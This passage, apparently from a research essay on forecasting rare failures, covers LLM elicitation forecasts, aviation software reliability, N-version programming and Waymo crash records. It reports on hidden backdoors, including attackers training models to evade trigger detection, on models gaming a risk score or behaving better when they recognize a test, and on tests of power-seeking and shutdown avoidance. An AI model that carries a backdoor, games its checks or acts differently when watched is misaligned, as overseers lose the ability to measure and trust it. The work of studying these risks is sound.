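For large x the inner exponential is tiny, and 1 − exp(−e) is approximately e when e is tiny. The probability is therefore about exp(−(x − μ)/β), and its logarithm is a straight line in x. The other two types describe heavier tails and certain tails with an upper limit, and for these the logarithm follows a curve.

Jones and colleagues expect the Gumbel type by analogy with training. A language model's loss is −ln p for the desired text, and the logarithm of its average loss falls roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation. Picking the worst of n queries similarly optimizes for harmful text, so the worst query's score might rise linearly with ln n. The analogy supports trying a linear fit but doesn't prove that the relationship is linear. The theorem also describes a limit, and a given test may be too small to be near it.

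### How accurate the forecasts were

In the main experiment, a language model wrote 100,000 queries for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues calculated how likely two Claude models and their two base versions were to reply with a fixed harmful sentence. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. They compared their method with a log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the test scores instead of a line to the top ten.

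The line's forecasts were off by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 for the baseline, a factor of about 250. A 50-fold error in either direction around a forecast of 1 in 10,000 gives a range from 1 in 500,000 to 1 in 200. That range is too wide to show that a model meets a strict safety limit, though developers could still use the forecast as a warning of a serious problem.

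The line came within a factor of ten of the true value in 72% of cases. If this figure and the average of 1.7 describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 2,000 on average. A developer cannot tell in advance whether their forecast is one of the bad ones. Larger tests improved the forecasts, and 86% were within a factor of ten when Jones and colleagues forecast from 900 queries to 90,000.

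Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates. The line's forecast was too low in 34% of cases, and the baseline's in 72%. A developer who treated the line's forecast as an upper limit would have been wrong about a third of the time.

They also made two other forecasts about the same behaviours:

| Average error in orders of magnitude | Line through the top ten | Log-normal baseline |
|---|---|---|
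| Highest elicitation probability | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of queries above a set elicitation probability | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Chance of at least one harmful reply, with one reply per query | 1.3 | 2.5 |

The baseline's error in forecasting the share of queries above a threshold rose from 3.3 to 4.0 orders of magnitude as the test grew from 100 to 1,000 queries. A bell curve fitted to all the scores mostly describes ordinary queries, and adding more of them provides little information about the extremes. The last row matters because the chance of at least one harmful reply can be high even when no single query is likely to produce one.

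A fixed sentence is only a proxy, since a model can give the same instructions in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues therefore sampled 100 to 500 replies to each query and checked them for a telltale keyword. The forecasts were then off by 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of 0.47 orders of magnitude. The forecasts predicted three quarters of the cases in which the highest elicitation probability was below 50% in the test but above 50% in deployment. Angell and colleagues have since made similar forecasts using importance-sampling estimates instead of the fixed sentence.

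In another experiment, which involved no attackers, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself, under 100,000 sets of instructions for roles such as sales or medical assistant. The forecast of the highest probability of a bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the baseline. When no instructions in the test had pushed that probability above 50%, which is when developers most need a forecast, the average error was 0.14 for the forecast and 0.18 for the baseline. A model's answers to such questions may also differ from what it would do in an open-ended task.

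All these deployments were at most about a thousand times as large as the test, so that the true values could be measured. Jones and colleagues expect the line to extend to billions of queries, but nobody has checked this. Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, add that the regular growth may reflect how harmfulness varies across a dataset's prompts more than it reflects the model. This doesn't invalidate a forecast for queries from the same source, but it means developers can't apply a fitted line to another source.

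### Three sources of error

Schwarzer and Niekum split the error in such forecasts into the parts caused by noise, by the curvature of the tail, and by a rare kind of input missing from the test.

The noise comes from fitting a line to a few random scores, and it differs between models only in scale. It usually makes the forecast too high. The method assumes that 1 query in n reaches the highest of n scores, but on a logarithmic scale the top score is on average rarer than that, so the line rises too fast. When the deployment is 100 times as large as the test, the average forecast for a perfectly straight tail would be correct for a deployment 4.6 times as large as the actual one. This may help explain why only 34% of the forecasts by Jones and colleagues were too low.

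A different way of placing the scores can remove this bias, but the random error remains. Suppose the clinic's chatbot has a perfectly straight tail, and its true highest elicitation probability among 20,000 messages is about 3%. By Schwarzer and Niekum's figures, a typical error would put the forecast at either about 0.07% or about 17%.

Curvature makes the forecast too high if scores grow more slowly than the line as the number of inputs increases, and too low if they grow faster.

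The third source always lowers the forecast. Suppose that one message in 100,000 to the clinic is in a dialect in which the chatbot recommends a dangerous dose 90% of the time. A test of 1,000 messages has a 99% chance of containing no such message, while a million messages contain about ten. The forecast of 22% comes entirely from ordinary messages. Now suppose that safety training makes every exponent in the table ten times as large but doesn't affect replies in the dialect. The forecast for a million messages falls to about 1 in 3 million, but the true value is still 90%.

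Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on 85,601 English prompts labeled toxic in WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. They calculated how likely each of eleven open models, with 270 million to 32 billion parameters, was to begin its reply with an offensive word. Forecasts made from 44 test prompts were too low for all eleven models at some deployment sizes. At the size where each model's forecast was worst, the true highest probability was typically 5 to 246 times the forecast, depending on the model. Larger models were not consistently easier or harder to forecast.

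These are worst cases from very small tests, so they overstate the error at a typical deployment size. With larger samples from the same collection, the forecast was instead too high for other risk scores, namely reply length and a measure of toxicity, probably because these scores have a ceiling and the line continues past it. For the probability of an offensive first word in one model, the forecast was too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 25,000. A developer therefore can't make the forecast safe by always correcting it in one direction.

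### Training a model to be easier to forecast

A better forecasting method doesn't help when a model behaves very differently on common and rare inputs and the test contains only common ones. Schwarzer and Niekum therefore change the model. During training, they repeatedly split a large set of inputs into a small test and a large simulated deployment, forecast the highest deployment scores from the test, and adjust the model to reduce the forecast error.

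This is dangerous because a forecast that is too low also becomes accurate if the model gets worse on common inputs. In one run without a safeguard against this, the squared error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of a failure rose from 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method therefore uses only the adjustments to each score that would lower the risk.

In the first test setting, a small language model had to keep a password secret. About 0.3% of the prompts were attacks optimized against that model, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none and a deployment of 891 prompts usually contained at least one. Training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. The typical forecast had been off by a factor of about 57, and after training it was off by a factor of 1.8. Training the model only to leak less cut the squared error by a factor of less than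 6.

In the second setting, an agent had to cross a grid without stepping on traps, and about 0.15% of the layouts were full of them. Training for forecastability cut the forecast's squared error by a factor of 14, about the same as the factor of 15 from ordinary training for higher reward. Training for forecastability did better only after both forecasts received a simple statistical correction, which raised its factor to 52 and that of ordinary training to 26.

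The first attempts on the toxic prompts ruined the models, which then replied mostly with asterisks. A gentler version cut the squared error by a factor of 3.2, and its models still answered 79 of 80 ordinary prompts normally.

In both main settings, the training data contained the rare kind of input. The method can teach a model to behave more regularly on rare inputs that developers already have, but Schwarzer and Niekum did not test it on kinds of input absent from training. They also warn that a model may learn to lower its score without becoming safer, for instance by leaking the password later in its reply. They checked thousands of longer replies from a larger model for such leaks and found none after training.

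### Do catastrophic failures have precursors?

All these forecasts assume that the worst failures in deployment lie on the same curve as the near-failures in the test. This assumption can fail completely when a single rare trigger sets off a behaviour.

Research on backdoors, which are behaviours that someone has hidden in a model, provides the clearest cases. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) describes a network that contains the public key of a digital signature scheme. The network behaves normally unless its input carries a valid signature, which only the holder of the private key can produce. An almost valid signature brings the network no closer to misbehaving than any other invalid one. As *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) explains, hiding such a backdoor from anyone who sees only inputs and outputs requires only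 that one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. The network's scores on ordinary inputs would look like those of a clean model, and so would the forecast based on them.

Random users would almost never produce a valid signature, but a simpler trigger could well occur in a large deployment. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small models to agree with a user's wrong answer whenever a certain phrase came first. The models did so almost every time, and their accuracy without it stayed about the same. Khilar notes that nothing in such a model's ordinary behaviour reveals the phrase.

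Inputs on a related topic need not be near-failures either. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, one was related to the trigger, but it was an ordinary question about a book title and would not have activated the backdoor.

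There are also reasons to expect precursors. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the original trigger also produced harmful replies, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. Training on examples seems to teach a model something broader than one exact phrase. Khilar also cites an argument that the cryptographic proofs assume an attacker who constructs the network's weights directly. An attacker who can only train the model on poisoned examples can install only triggers that training can learn, and according to this argument, a defender with access to the weights can reconstruct those triggers.

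Khilar's own method, which doesn't run the model, found part of the trigger phrase in the weights of all 14 ordinary backdoored models in the main test. But the method failed when the attacker also trained the model to evade it, and the backdoor still worked. So even when a trigger leaves traces, they may not show up in the score testers chose, and an attacker may be able to hide them.

The evidence for precursors is better for failures that nobody planted. Jones and colleagues found that many queries a model normally refuses have a small but measurable chance of getting a harmful answer, and Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request can change this chance by several orders of magnitude. Pernice and Aranguri studied models intermediate between a safety-trained model and a version of it with the tendency to refuse removed. As the intermediate models got closer to the safety-trained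 one, the logarithm of the rate of harmful answers fell in a nearly straight line. They extended this line to predict which requests the safety-trained model would answer at least once in 100,000 tries, using up to 30 times fewer samples than direct testing. They caution that the pattern may not hold elsewhere.

These results suggest that safety training often weakens a harmful tendency without removing it, in which case near-failures should be expected. They provide much less evidence about a system that behaves differently only once it recognizes a particular situation. The test scores can't show which case applies.

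Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to measure elicitation probabilities after release and updating the forecast as new queries arrive. This would show whether the tail starts to depart from its earlier trend, and it might catch a rare kind of input while its failures are still mild. But it would give no warning of a trigger without precursors. If one message in ten million contained such a trigger, the operators could record several million harmless scores before the first catastrophe.

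## Test and fault records of life-critical software

Ordinary software can also fail without precursors. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a program fails on specific, non-obvious combinations of events, rather than when some measurable stress gets too high. Engineers therefore can't overload it in a test and infer a safety margin, as they can with many mechanical parts. Yet aviation sets extremely low limits on failure rates, and engineers have argued for decades about how anyone could show that software meets them.

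### One failure in a billion hours

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) calls a failure condition catastrophic if it would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. On airliners, no single failure may cause such a condition, and each such condition must be "extremely improbable". The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) defines this as not expected to occur during the total operating life of all aircraft of that type, with a probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour or less.

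The limit of one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. The British regulator put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to the design of aircraft systems, so it wanted accidents from that cause to happen less than once in 10 million hours. It then assumed that an aircraft has at most 100 kinds of catastrophic system failure, and allowed each a hundredth of that rate.

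Littlewood and Strigini note that, at the permitted failure rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of at least one failure of a given kind in 30 years. This assumes 100 million flight hours in total, or about 3,300 per aircraft per year. If all 100 kinds of failure occurred at that rate, the fleet could expect ten catastrophes, so the requirement is less strict than it sounds.

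### Ten billion hours of testing

In 1993, Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, calculated how long it would take to test a system that may fail with a probability of one in a billion during a ten-hour flight. If the failure rate is constant, the mean time to failure is about 10/10^-9, or 10 billion hours. Testing several copies at once shortens the wait in proportion:

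| Copies on test | Average time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.14 million years |
| 10 | 114,000 years |
| 100 | 11,400 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

These are averages for a system that only just meets the requirement. By the rule of three, 95% confidence would take three times as long, with no failures in that time. The requirement is ten times as strict as the FAA's hourly figure. Butler and Finelli add that such systems are usually too expensive for anyone to test more than ten copies. Even with ten copies, testing to the FAA's figure would take over 11,000 years.

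Faster testing helps only if the system receives inputs infrequently in use. If a system receives one input a month and each input takes a tenth of a second to test, testing would take just 16 days. But a flight control system processes about ten inputs per second, or 360,000 in ten hours, so it must fail on no more than about one input in 360 trillion.

### Extrapolating from repairs

The failure rate usually falls as developers repair the faults they find. A reliability growth model fits a trend to this decline and predicts the failure rate after the latest repair, so developers might not need to test the final version.

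Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the data of an experiment with six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. In the fitted trend, the probability falls by a factor of about four with each repair. If the trend continued, removing 23 bugs would reduce the failure rate to one in 360 trillion inputs.

But the developers would have to find the 23rd bug before they could remove it. According to the trend, it causes a failure about once in 107 trillion inputs, so at a tenth of a second per input they would wait 340,000 years on average to see it. For the other five programs, the average wait for the last bug would be between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

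For this program, the extrapolation cuts the testing time only to about a third, because the last bug causes failures hardly more often than the requirement allows. It also assumes that a trend fitted to six points holds over another eleven orders of magnitude. The last three observed repairs each reduced the failure probability by a factor of only about 1.5 on average.

Progress also slowed in a command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed. They used a growth model to estimate its mean time to the next failure at different stages of debugging:

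| Failures so far | Total testing time | Estimated mean time to next failure |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 6,380 seconds | 289 seconds |
| 70 | 16,186 seconds | 438 seconds |
| 100 | 42,015 seconds | 776 seconds |
| 130 | 74,364 seconds | 1,054 seconds |

Between the 40th and the 130th failure, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold, but the mean time to failure grew less than fourfold. The first repairs to real programs help a lot because the most common faults tend to show up first, whereas every repair in the earlier example with 10,000 equally rare failure modes helped little. Later faults in real programs take longer to find, and removing them helps less.

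Data on nine IBM products, published by Adams in 1984 and reproduced in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* (Littlewood, 2000), show how rare the remaining faults can be. In each product, about a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation, while about 1% or fewer each caused one about every 19 months. The figures for the first product imply that the most common 2% of its faults caused two thirds of its failures and the rarest third caused less than 1%.

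Once in 5,000 years is about once in 44 million hours. If a single fault this rare had catastrophic effects in an aircraft, it would exceed the one-in-a-billion per-hour limit by a factor of more than 20. Yet a test of 100,000 hours, more than eleven years, would miss it 99.8% of the time.

Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini cite evidence that in some large systems, repairs eventually become as likely to make the program worse as better. For safety-critical software, Littlewood therefore considers it prudent to treat a repaired program as a new one and count only the failure-free testing since the last repair.

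### Programs that fail together

N-version programming might avoid the need to test directly down to one failure in a billion, but it assumes that the versions fail independently. Several teams write the same program separately, and the system runs all the versions and follows the majority. Suppose three versions each fail on one input in a million. If they fail independently, two or more fail together on about 3 × (10^-6)², or 3 in a trillion, inputs. Butler and Finelli calculate that, at one input per second, this is about 1 in 100 million per hour, although each version needs only a moderate amount of testing. Without independence, the hourly probability could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

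*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested the assumption that separately written versions of a program fail independently. Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification without discussing it with one another. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Each version first had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 versions on the same million random inputs and compared the results with those of a carefully checked reference program.

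Six of the 27 versions never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 inputs, at least two versions failed. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such inputs. On two inputs, eight versions failed. One version from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and one version from Irvine also failed on all 323. If those two had failed independently, the expected number of joint failures would have been 0.3.

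Some programmers had made the same mistake. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot the 180-degree case. About half of all the faults appeared in two or more programs, and Knight and Leveson did not think an unclear specification was to blame.

Programs can fail together even if their programmers make different mistakes, because some inputs are harder than others. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard, and that each version of a program has a 10% chance of failing on any hard input, independently of the other versions, and never fails on an easy one. Two versions then fail together on 1% × 10% × 10% of inputs, or one in 10,000. Each version fails on 0.1% of inputs overall, so multiplying the two overall rates would give one in a million, which is 100 times too low. In general, the probability that two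 such versions both fail is the square of their average failure probability plus the variance of that probability across inputs, so multiplying the overall rates is correct only if all inputs are equally hard.

The experiment was limited to a single problem and to programs of at most about 1,000 lines, and most of the students had little professional experience. Some proponents of N-version programming attacked the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of making inaccurate statements about it.

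*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. Of 69 combinations of agent software, AI model and programming language, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 tests. At least two of these programs failed on the same input for 429 of a million inputs, whereas 115 such inputs would be expected if the programs failed independently. Joint failures remained common between programs in different languages and from different agents. Many of the programs had the same geometrical error, confusing the smallest circle containing three points with the circle passing through all three.

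Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 for a majority vote among three, averaged over all possible trios. But if the programs had failed independently, the average for three would have been about 0.3. An engineer who assumed independence would therefore have underestimated the voting system's failure rate by a factor of about 400.

Testers also can't confirm independence at the level they need. In an example from Butler and Finelli, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independence would make joint failures rarer than one in a billion hours. Suppose the versions actually fail together once in 10 million hours. A test of 100 years would most likely show no joint failure, and the testers might wrongly conclude that the versions are independent. Experiments like these can refute independence where joint failures are common enough to observe,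 but they can't establish it for extremely rare ones.

Multiplying the failure probabilities of two layers is easier to defend if one layer is simple enough to be free of design faults. The Sizewell B nuclear power station has protection software of about 100,000 lines, backed up by a much simpler hard-wired system. Suppose that the software fails on one demand in 10,000, and that engineers are 99% sure that the backup has no design faults. Littlewood assumes, conservatively, that a flawed backup fails whenever the software does. The probability that both fail is then 10^-4 × 0.01, or one in a million. This still assumes that the software's failures are unrelated to whether the backup is flawed, but Littlewood finds that more plausible than independent failures of two complex programs. The engineers would also have to justify their 99% confidence, which would be far easier with a proof about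 a simple device than with testing.

### What certifiers rely on instead

Aviation authorities do not require manufacturers to show by testing that software meets the one-in-a-billion figure. The FAA acknowledges that exhaustive testing of complex systems can be impossible or impractical, and it accepts "development assurance" instead. The manufacturer defines the system's requirements, checks that they are complete and correct, and verifies that the design meets them. The worse the possible consequences of an error, the more rigorous this work has to be.

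DO-178B, an industry standard from 1992, contains no numerical limits for software errors. It explains that none of the methods its drafters examined for estimating the probability of such errors gave sufficiently trustworthy results. Littlewood and Strigini regard this as an admission that certification relies on a method that cannot show that the safety requirement is met.

Good development practice surely prevents many errors, but nobody knows how low a failure rate it achieves. Littlewood found surprisingly little data on the reliability of programs produced by particular development processes. Even good data would give only the average reliability for a process, and a new program could be much less reliable than average.

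Certifiers also favour simple designs and gradual change. A simple program leaves less room for unexpected interactions, and a small change to a trusted design leaves most of its record relevant. The FAA accepts engineering judgement without a numerical analysis for some complex systems, provided that the manufacturer can rigorously show that they are similar to an earlier system that complies. Littlewood and Strigini argue that this approach is difficult to extend to software because there is no accepted measure of how similar two programs are, and because a small change in one part can have unforeseen effects elsewhere.

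A mathematical proof can cover every input, as in the verification of neural networks, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, and the real product may differ from that description. For example, engineers might prove that an aircraft's brakes engage only when a sensor reports that the wheels are on the ground. If the sensor is wrong, the brakes could still engage in the air. The specification may also omit something important, and the proof may contain a mistake. Littlewood and Strigini point out that a faulty proof gives no information about the failure rate, which could be very low or very high.

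The FAA has kept its probability figures because aircraft certified with them have been acceptably safe in service. Littlewood agrees that the records of recent airliners vindicate the claims made before they flew, though equally competent engineers were wrong about the Ariane 5 rocket. A good service record is evidence of safety, but it is available only after deployment and supports only a limited claim. If the fleet of 1,000 aircraft flew its full 100 million hours without a particular failure, the rule of three would put an upper bound on its rate of 3 in 100 million per hour, which is still 30 times the limit.

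### When testing is enough

Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, argues that engineers can sometimes measure what they need, and that not doing so can misdirect their effort. Suppose an accident happens if a mechanical part fails, or if a program and its mechanical backup both fail. The part fails with a probability of 1 in 100,000, and the backup with a probability of 1 in 100. If analysts assume that the program practically never fails, they will spend their effort on the mechanical part. But if the evidence supports only a failure probability of 1 in 100 for the program, the program and its backup fail together with a probability of 1 in 10,000, assuming independence, which is ten times the risk from the mechanical part.

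For software that acts only on demand, about 4.6 million tests without a failure are enough to show with 99% confidence that the probability of failure is at most one in a million. Ashmore considers this feasible for many small programs. Sometimes testers can try every possible input, which removes the need for statistics. Ashmore's team ran 320 tests per second on each processor core for a control algorithm already in use. At that speed, a 32-core computer would need less than a day to try all of the roughly 134 million possible inputs to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three yes-or-no values. Some monitoring programs have to act in only a few million situations, and testers could try all of those.

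Ashmore accepts that software running continuously is much harder to test, because the 4.6 million tests become 4.6 million hours. Checking the answers took most of the time in Ashmore's tests, and without the checks each core could run about a million cases per second. At that speed, a single core could run Butler and Finelli's 360 trillion inputs in about 11 years, but with the checks it would take about 36,000 years. Many cores could share the work, but a real flight control system would be slower to simulate than this small algorithm, and its response can depend on earlier inputs.

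Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini were disappointed by how little the field had learned from experience. Tools for proof had improved, but nobody was collecting data on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false. Requirements had also become stricter. The protection system for a proposed British reactor was supposed to fail no more than once in a billion demands, compared with once in 10 million for Sizewell B two decades earlier.

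Littlewood and Strigini disagreed both with engineers who concluded from the limits of testing that probabilities for software faults are useless and with those who concluded that certification without them must be right. They argued that people who disagree about whether a practice is good enough are disagreeing about how likely it is to prevent accidents. If the evidence falls short of the requirement, they wrote, society can deploy the system with limited confidence, refuse to deploy it, or openly accept a less strict requirement. At Sizewell B, experts agreed that the evidence for the main protection software supported a target of one failure in 1,000 demands, not the original one in 10,000. A reassessment of the safety case for the whole plant found that one in 1,000 was enough.

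## Records of automated cars and language models in use

Service records accumulate much faster for automated cars and chatbots than for airliners. One robotaxi company's cars drive millions of miles a week, and language models answer billions of queries a day. Operators can therefore measure failure rates that were too low for any test before release to measure, but the public is exposed to the failures while the data accumulate.

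### How many miles a claim about deaths takes

In 2016, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, compared them with human drivers in the United States, who had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, the cars need to drive this far without a death:

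n = 2.996 / (1.09 × 10^-8) = 275 million miles.

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years.

A fleet can be safer than human drivers and still be likely to fail a test that requires 275 million miles without a death. If its death rate is 20% below the human rate, it has only a 9% chance of passing. Even a fleet ten times as safe as human drivers would fail about a quarter of the time.

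A fairer test allows some deaths and asks whether there are clearly fewer than human drivers would have caused. Let H be the human death rate per mile and λ the rate for the cars. Over n miles the cars cause λn deaths on average, with a standard deviation of about √(λn). For 95% confidence, the count has to be 1.645 standard deviations below Hn. For an 80% chance that it is, the average has to be another 0.842 standard deviations lower. Solving for n gives

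n = λ × ( (1.645 + 0.842) / (H − λ) )².

The formula requires about 11 billion miles if λ is 20% below H, and 215 billion if it is 5% below. Kalra and Paddock also give a figure of 5 billion miles for the 20% case, but this leaves out the 0.842, so a safer fleet would have only an even chance of being shown to be safer.

| Event, with its rate for human drivers per 100 million miles | Miles without any event, to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate the rate to within 20% | Miles to show a 20% improvement |
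|---|---|---|---|
| Death (1.09) | 275 million | 8.8 billion | 11 billion |
| Reported injury (77) | 3.9 million | 125 million | 161 million |
| Reported crash (190) | 1.6 million | 51 million | 65 million |

Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before release. They also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a human rate of 1.1 to 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the top of that range, 214 million miles without a death would be enough to meet the benchmark.

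### What 271 million driverless miles show

By the end of June 2026, the robotaxi company Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance in RAND's first calculation. Waymo compares its number of crashes, regardless of fault, with the number expected of human drivers in the same parts of five areas. The counts below are calculated from the percentages and differences Waymo publishes. The intervals use the Poisson distribution and assume the human crash rate is known exactly.

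| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85% to 99% |

Waymo's estimated reduction in injury crashes hardly changed as its mileage grew. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) reports that the company's first peer-reviewed comparison with human drivers, over 7.1 million miles, already found 80% fewer crashes with injuries. A later comparison covered 56.7 million miles, enough to split the crashes into eleven types. Human drivers would have had only one or two serious crashes in 7.1 million miles, too few to measure a reduction. Thirty-eight times as much driving has added little to what Waymo knew about the average crash, but it has made a reduction in serious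 crashes measurable.

The same limit applies to Waymo's results for individual cities. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in both Los Angeles and Atlanta. Human drivers would be expected to have about ten such crashes over the same distance in Los Angeles, so having none is strong evidence that Waymo's cars are safer there. The evidence from Atlanta is weaker, because average human drivers would be expected to have about two and would have none 15% of the time.

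Because there are so few serious crashes, how they are classified also matters. Waymo counts a crash as serious only if a police report confirms it, and lists the case as unknown if it cannot get the report in time. Three more serious crashes would double the count, although the reduction would still be about 90%.

*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an independent comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. Companies have to report even trivial contacts, while people often don't report real crashes, so the researchers counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes, 68% fewer than expected for human drivers, with a 95% interval of about 59% to 75% that accounts only for chance. The reduction was 35% in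 San Francisco, and in Austin, where there was little data, Waymo's rate was 4% higher. No other company publishes its driverless mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often its cars crash.

Waymo gives no separate figure for deaths because it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result. At the national rate, human drivers would have caused three or four deaths over the same distance. A single death would raise the mileage required by RAND's first test from 275 million to 435 million, but might reveal little about the driverless car. In August 2026, for example, CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reported a death in Dallas in which another car had struck the man before he hit the Waymo.

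The answer may come fairly soon, though. Suppose that Waymo's cars cut deaths by 80%, about as much as they cut injuries. They would then have an 87% chance of two deaths or fewer in about 580 million miles, which would be few enough to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is below the 2013 human rate. The fleet drives over 4 million miles a week and is about a year and a half away from that total. Kalra and Paddock's estimate of hundreds of years assumed a fleet of 100 cars and a much smaller improvement.

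The 271 million miles are a total across all of Waymo's software releases, which Waymo pools because splitting the data would leave too little to analyse. Littlewood's cautious rule is to treat changed software as new, so the current release would have to start again from zero. Pooling is sensible for measuring what the service has done so far, but applying the result to the next release assumes that the update has introduced no rare new fault.

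### Minor crashes as predictors of deaths

Human drivers report about 174 crashes for every death. If driverless cars had the same ratio, the minor crashes recorded over a few million miles would be enough to estimate their death rate. *Localization Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) sets safety targets this way. It assumes one fatal crash per hundred incidents, based on the historical share of police-reported crashes that were fatal.

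Waymo's figures let us test whether the human ratio of serious-injury crashes to all injury crashes also holds for automated cars. Among human drivers, about one injury crash in 18 is serious. At that ratio, Waymo's 183 injury crashes would have included about ten serious ones. There were three, and a count that low would occur less than 1% of the time if the human ratio applied. Part of the gap may come from reporting, since Waymo reports minor injuries more completely than people do. The human ratio overestimated Waymo's serious-injury crashes, but a similar extrapolation to deaths could produce an underestimate.

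The ratio changes because driverless cars have different kinds of crashes. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections than expected, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Rear-end crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes and about a sixth of those expected with human drivers. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo’s most serious crashes were Waymo’s fault* sorted the worst crashes of one period by cause and found 24 in which another vehicle hit a stationary Waymo, usually from behind. A count made up mostly of such crashes mainly measures how other people drive, and is weak evidence about whether the software will one day fail to see a pedestrian.

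Near misses are more common than crashes, and engineers can extrapolate from them with extreme value theory, as Jones and colleagues did for chatbots. A common measure is time to collision, the gap between two road users divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Analysts fit a curve to the shortest times and extend it to zero, the point of collision. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) describes a study that applied this method to sensor data from automated cars in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles.

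Many encounters with less than 1.5 seconds to collision end safely, and *Simulating the Unseen* (2025) objects that this extrapolation relies on assumptions about the tail that are hard to verify. *Shape without scale* (2026) adds that the closest encounters, on which the curve depends most, have by far the largest relative measurement error. A half-metre error changes the time to collision by 2.5% when two cars are 20 metres apart, but by 50% when they are one metre apart. The curve also ends at contact, so estimating deaths requires a further assumption about how many collisions are fatal.

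Some deadly failures have no minor version. Kalra and Paddock mention crashes caused by a cyberattack. A faulty update could likewise affect thousands of cars on the same day, and data on minor collisions, however plentiful, would not help to predict it.

Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes of human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about the kinds of fatal crashes human drivers have, but it cannot cover deaths that only a driverless car would cause, because there are no human crashes of that kind to reconstruct.

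### Rare and common failures in language model traffic

Language models accumulate use far faster than cars. At a billion conversations a day, a failure with a probability of one in 10 million per conversation occurs about 100 times on the first day. But a failure may first appear in production because the tests were unlike real use, rather than because it is rare. In that case, more tests of the same kind would not have found it.

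OpenAI paused internal use of a model built for long tasks after a series of incidents. It then turned the observed failures into new tests and began to monitor whole sequences of actions instead of single ones. OpenAI reports that improvements on these tests led to safer behaviour in production, and recommends that tests match real use in the kind and length of tasks. A failure that takes hours to develop cannot show up in a ten-minute test, even if it happens in one in ten long tasks. A better test can fix this mismatch between testing and use.

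Models that recognize a test may behave better in it than they do with users. This was one reason OpenAI researchers tried deployment simulation, described in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They use recent conversations with earlier models to predict how often a new model will misbehave after release. Before releasing GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI registered predictions for 20 kinds of undesirable behaviour, such as lying about tool use, to compare with the actual rates afterwards.

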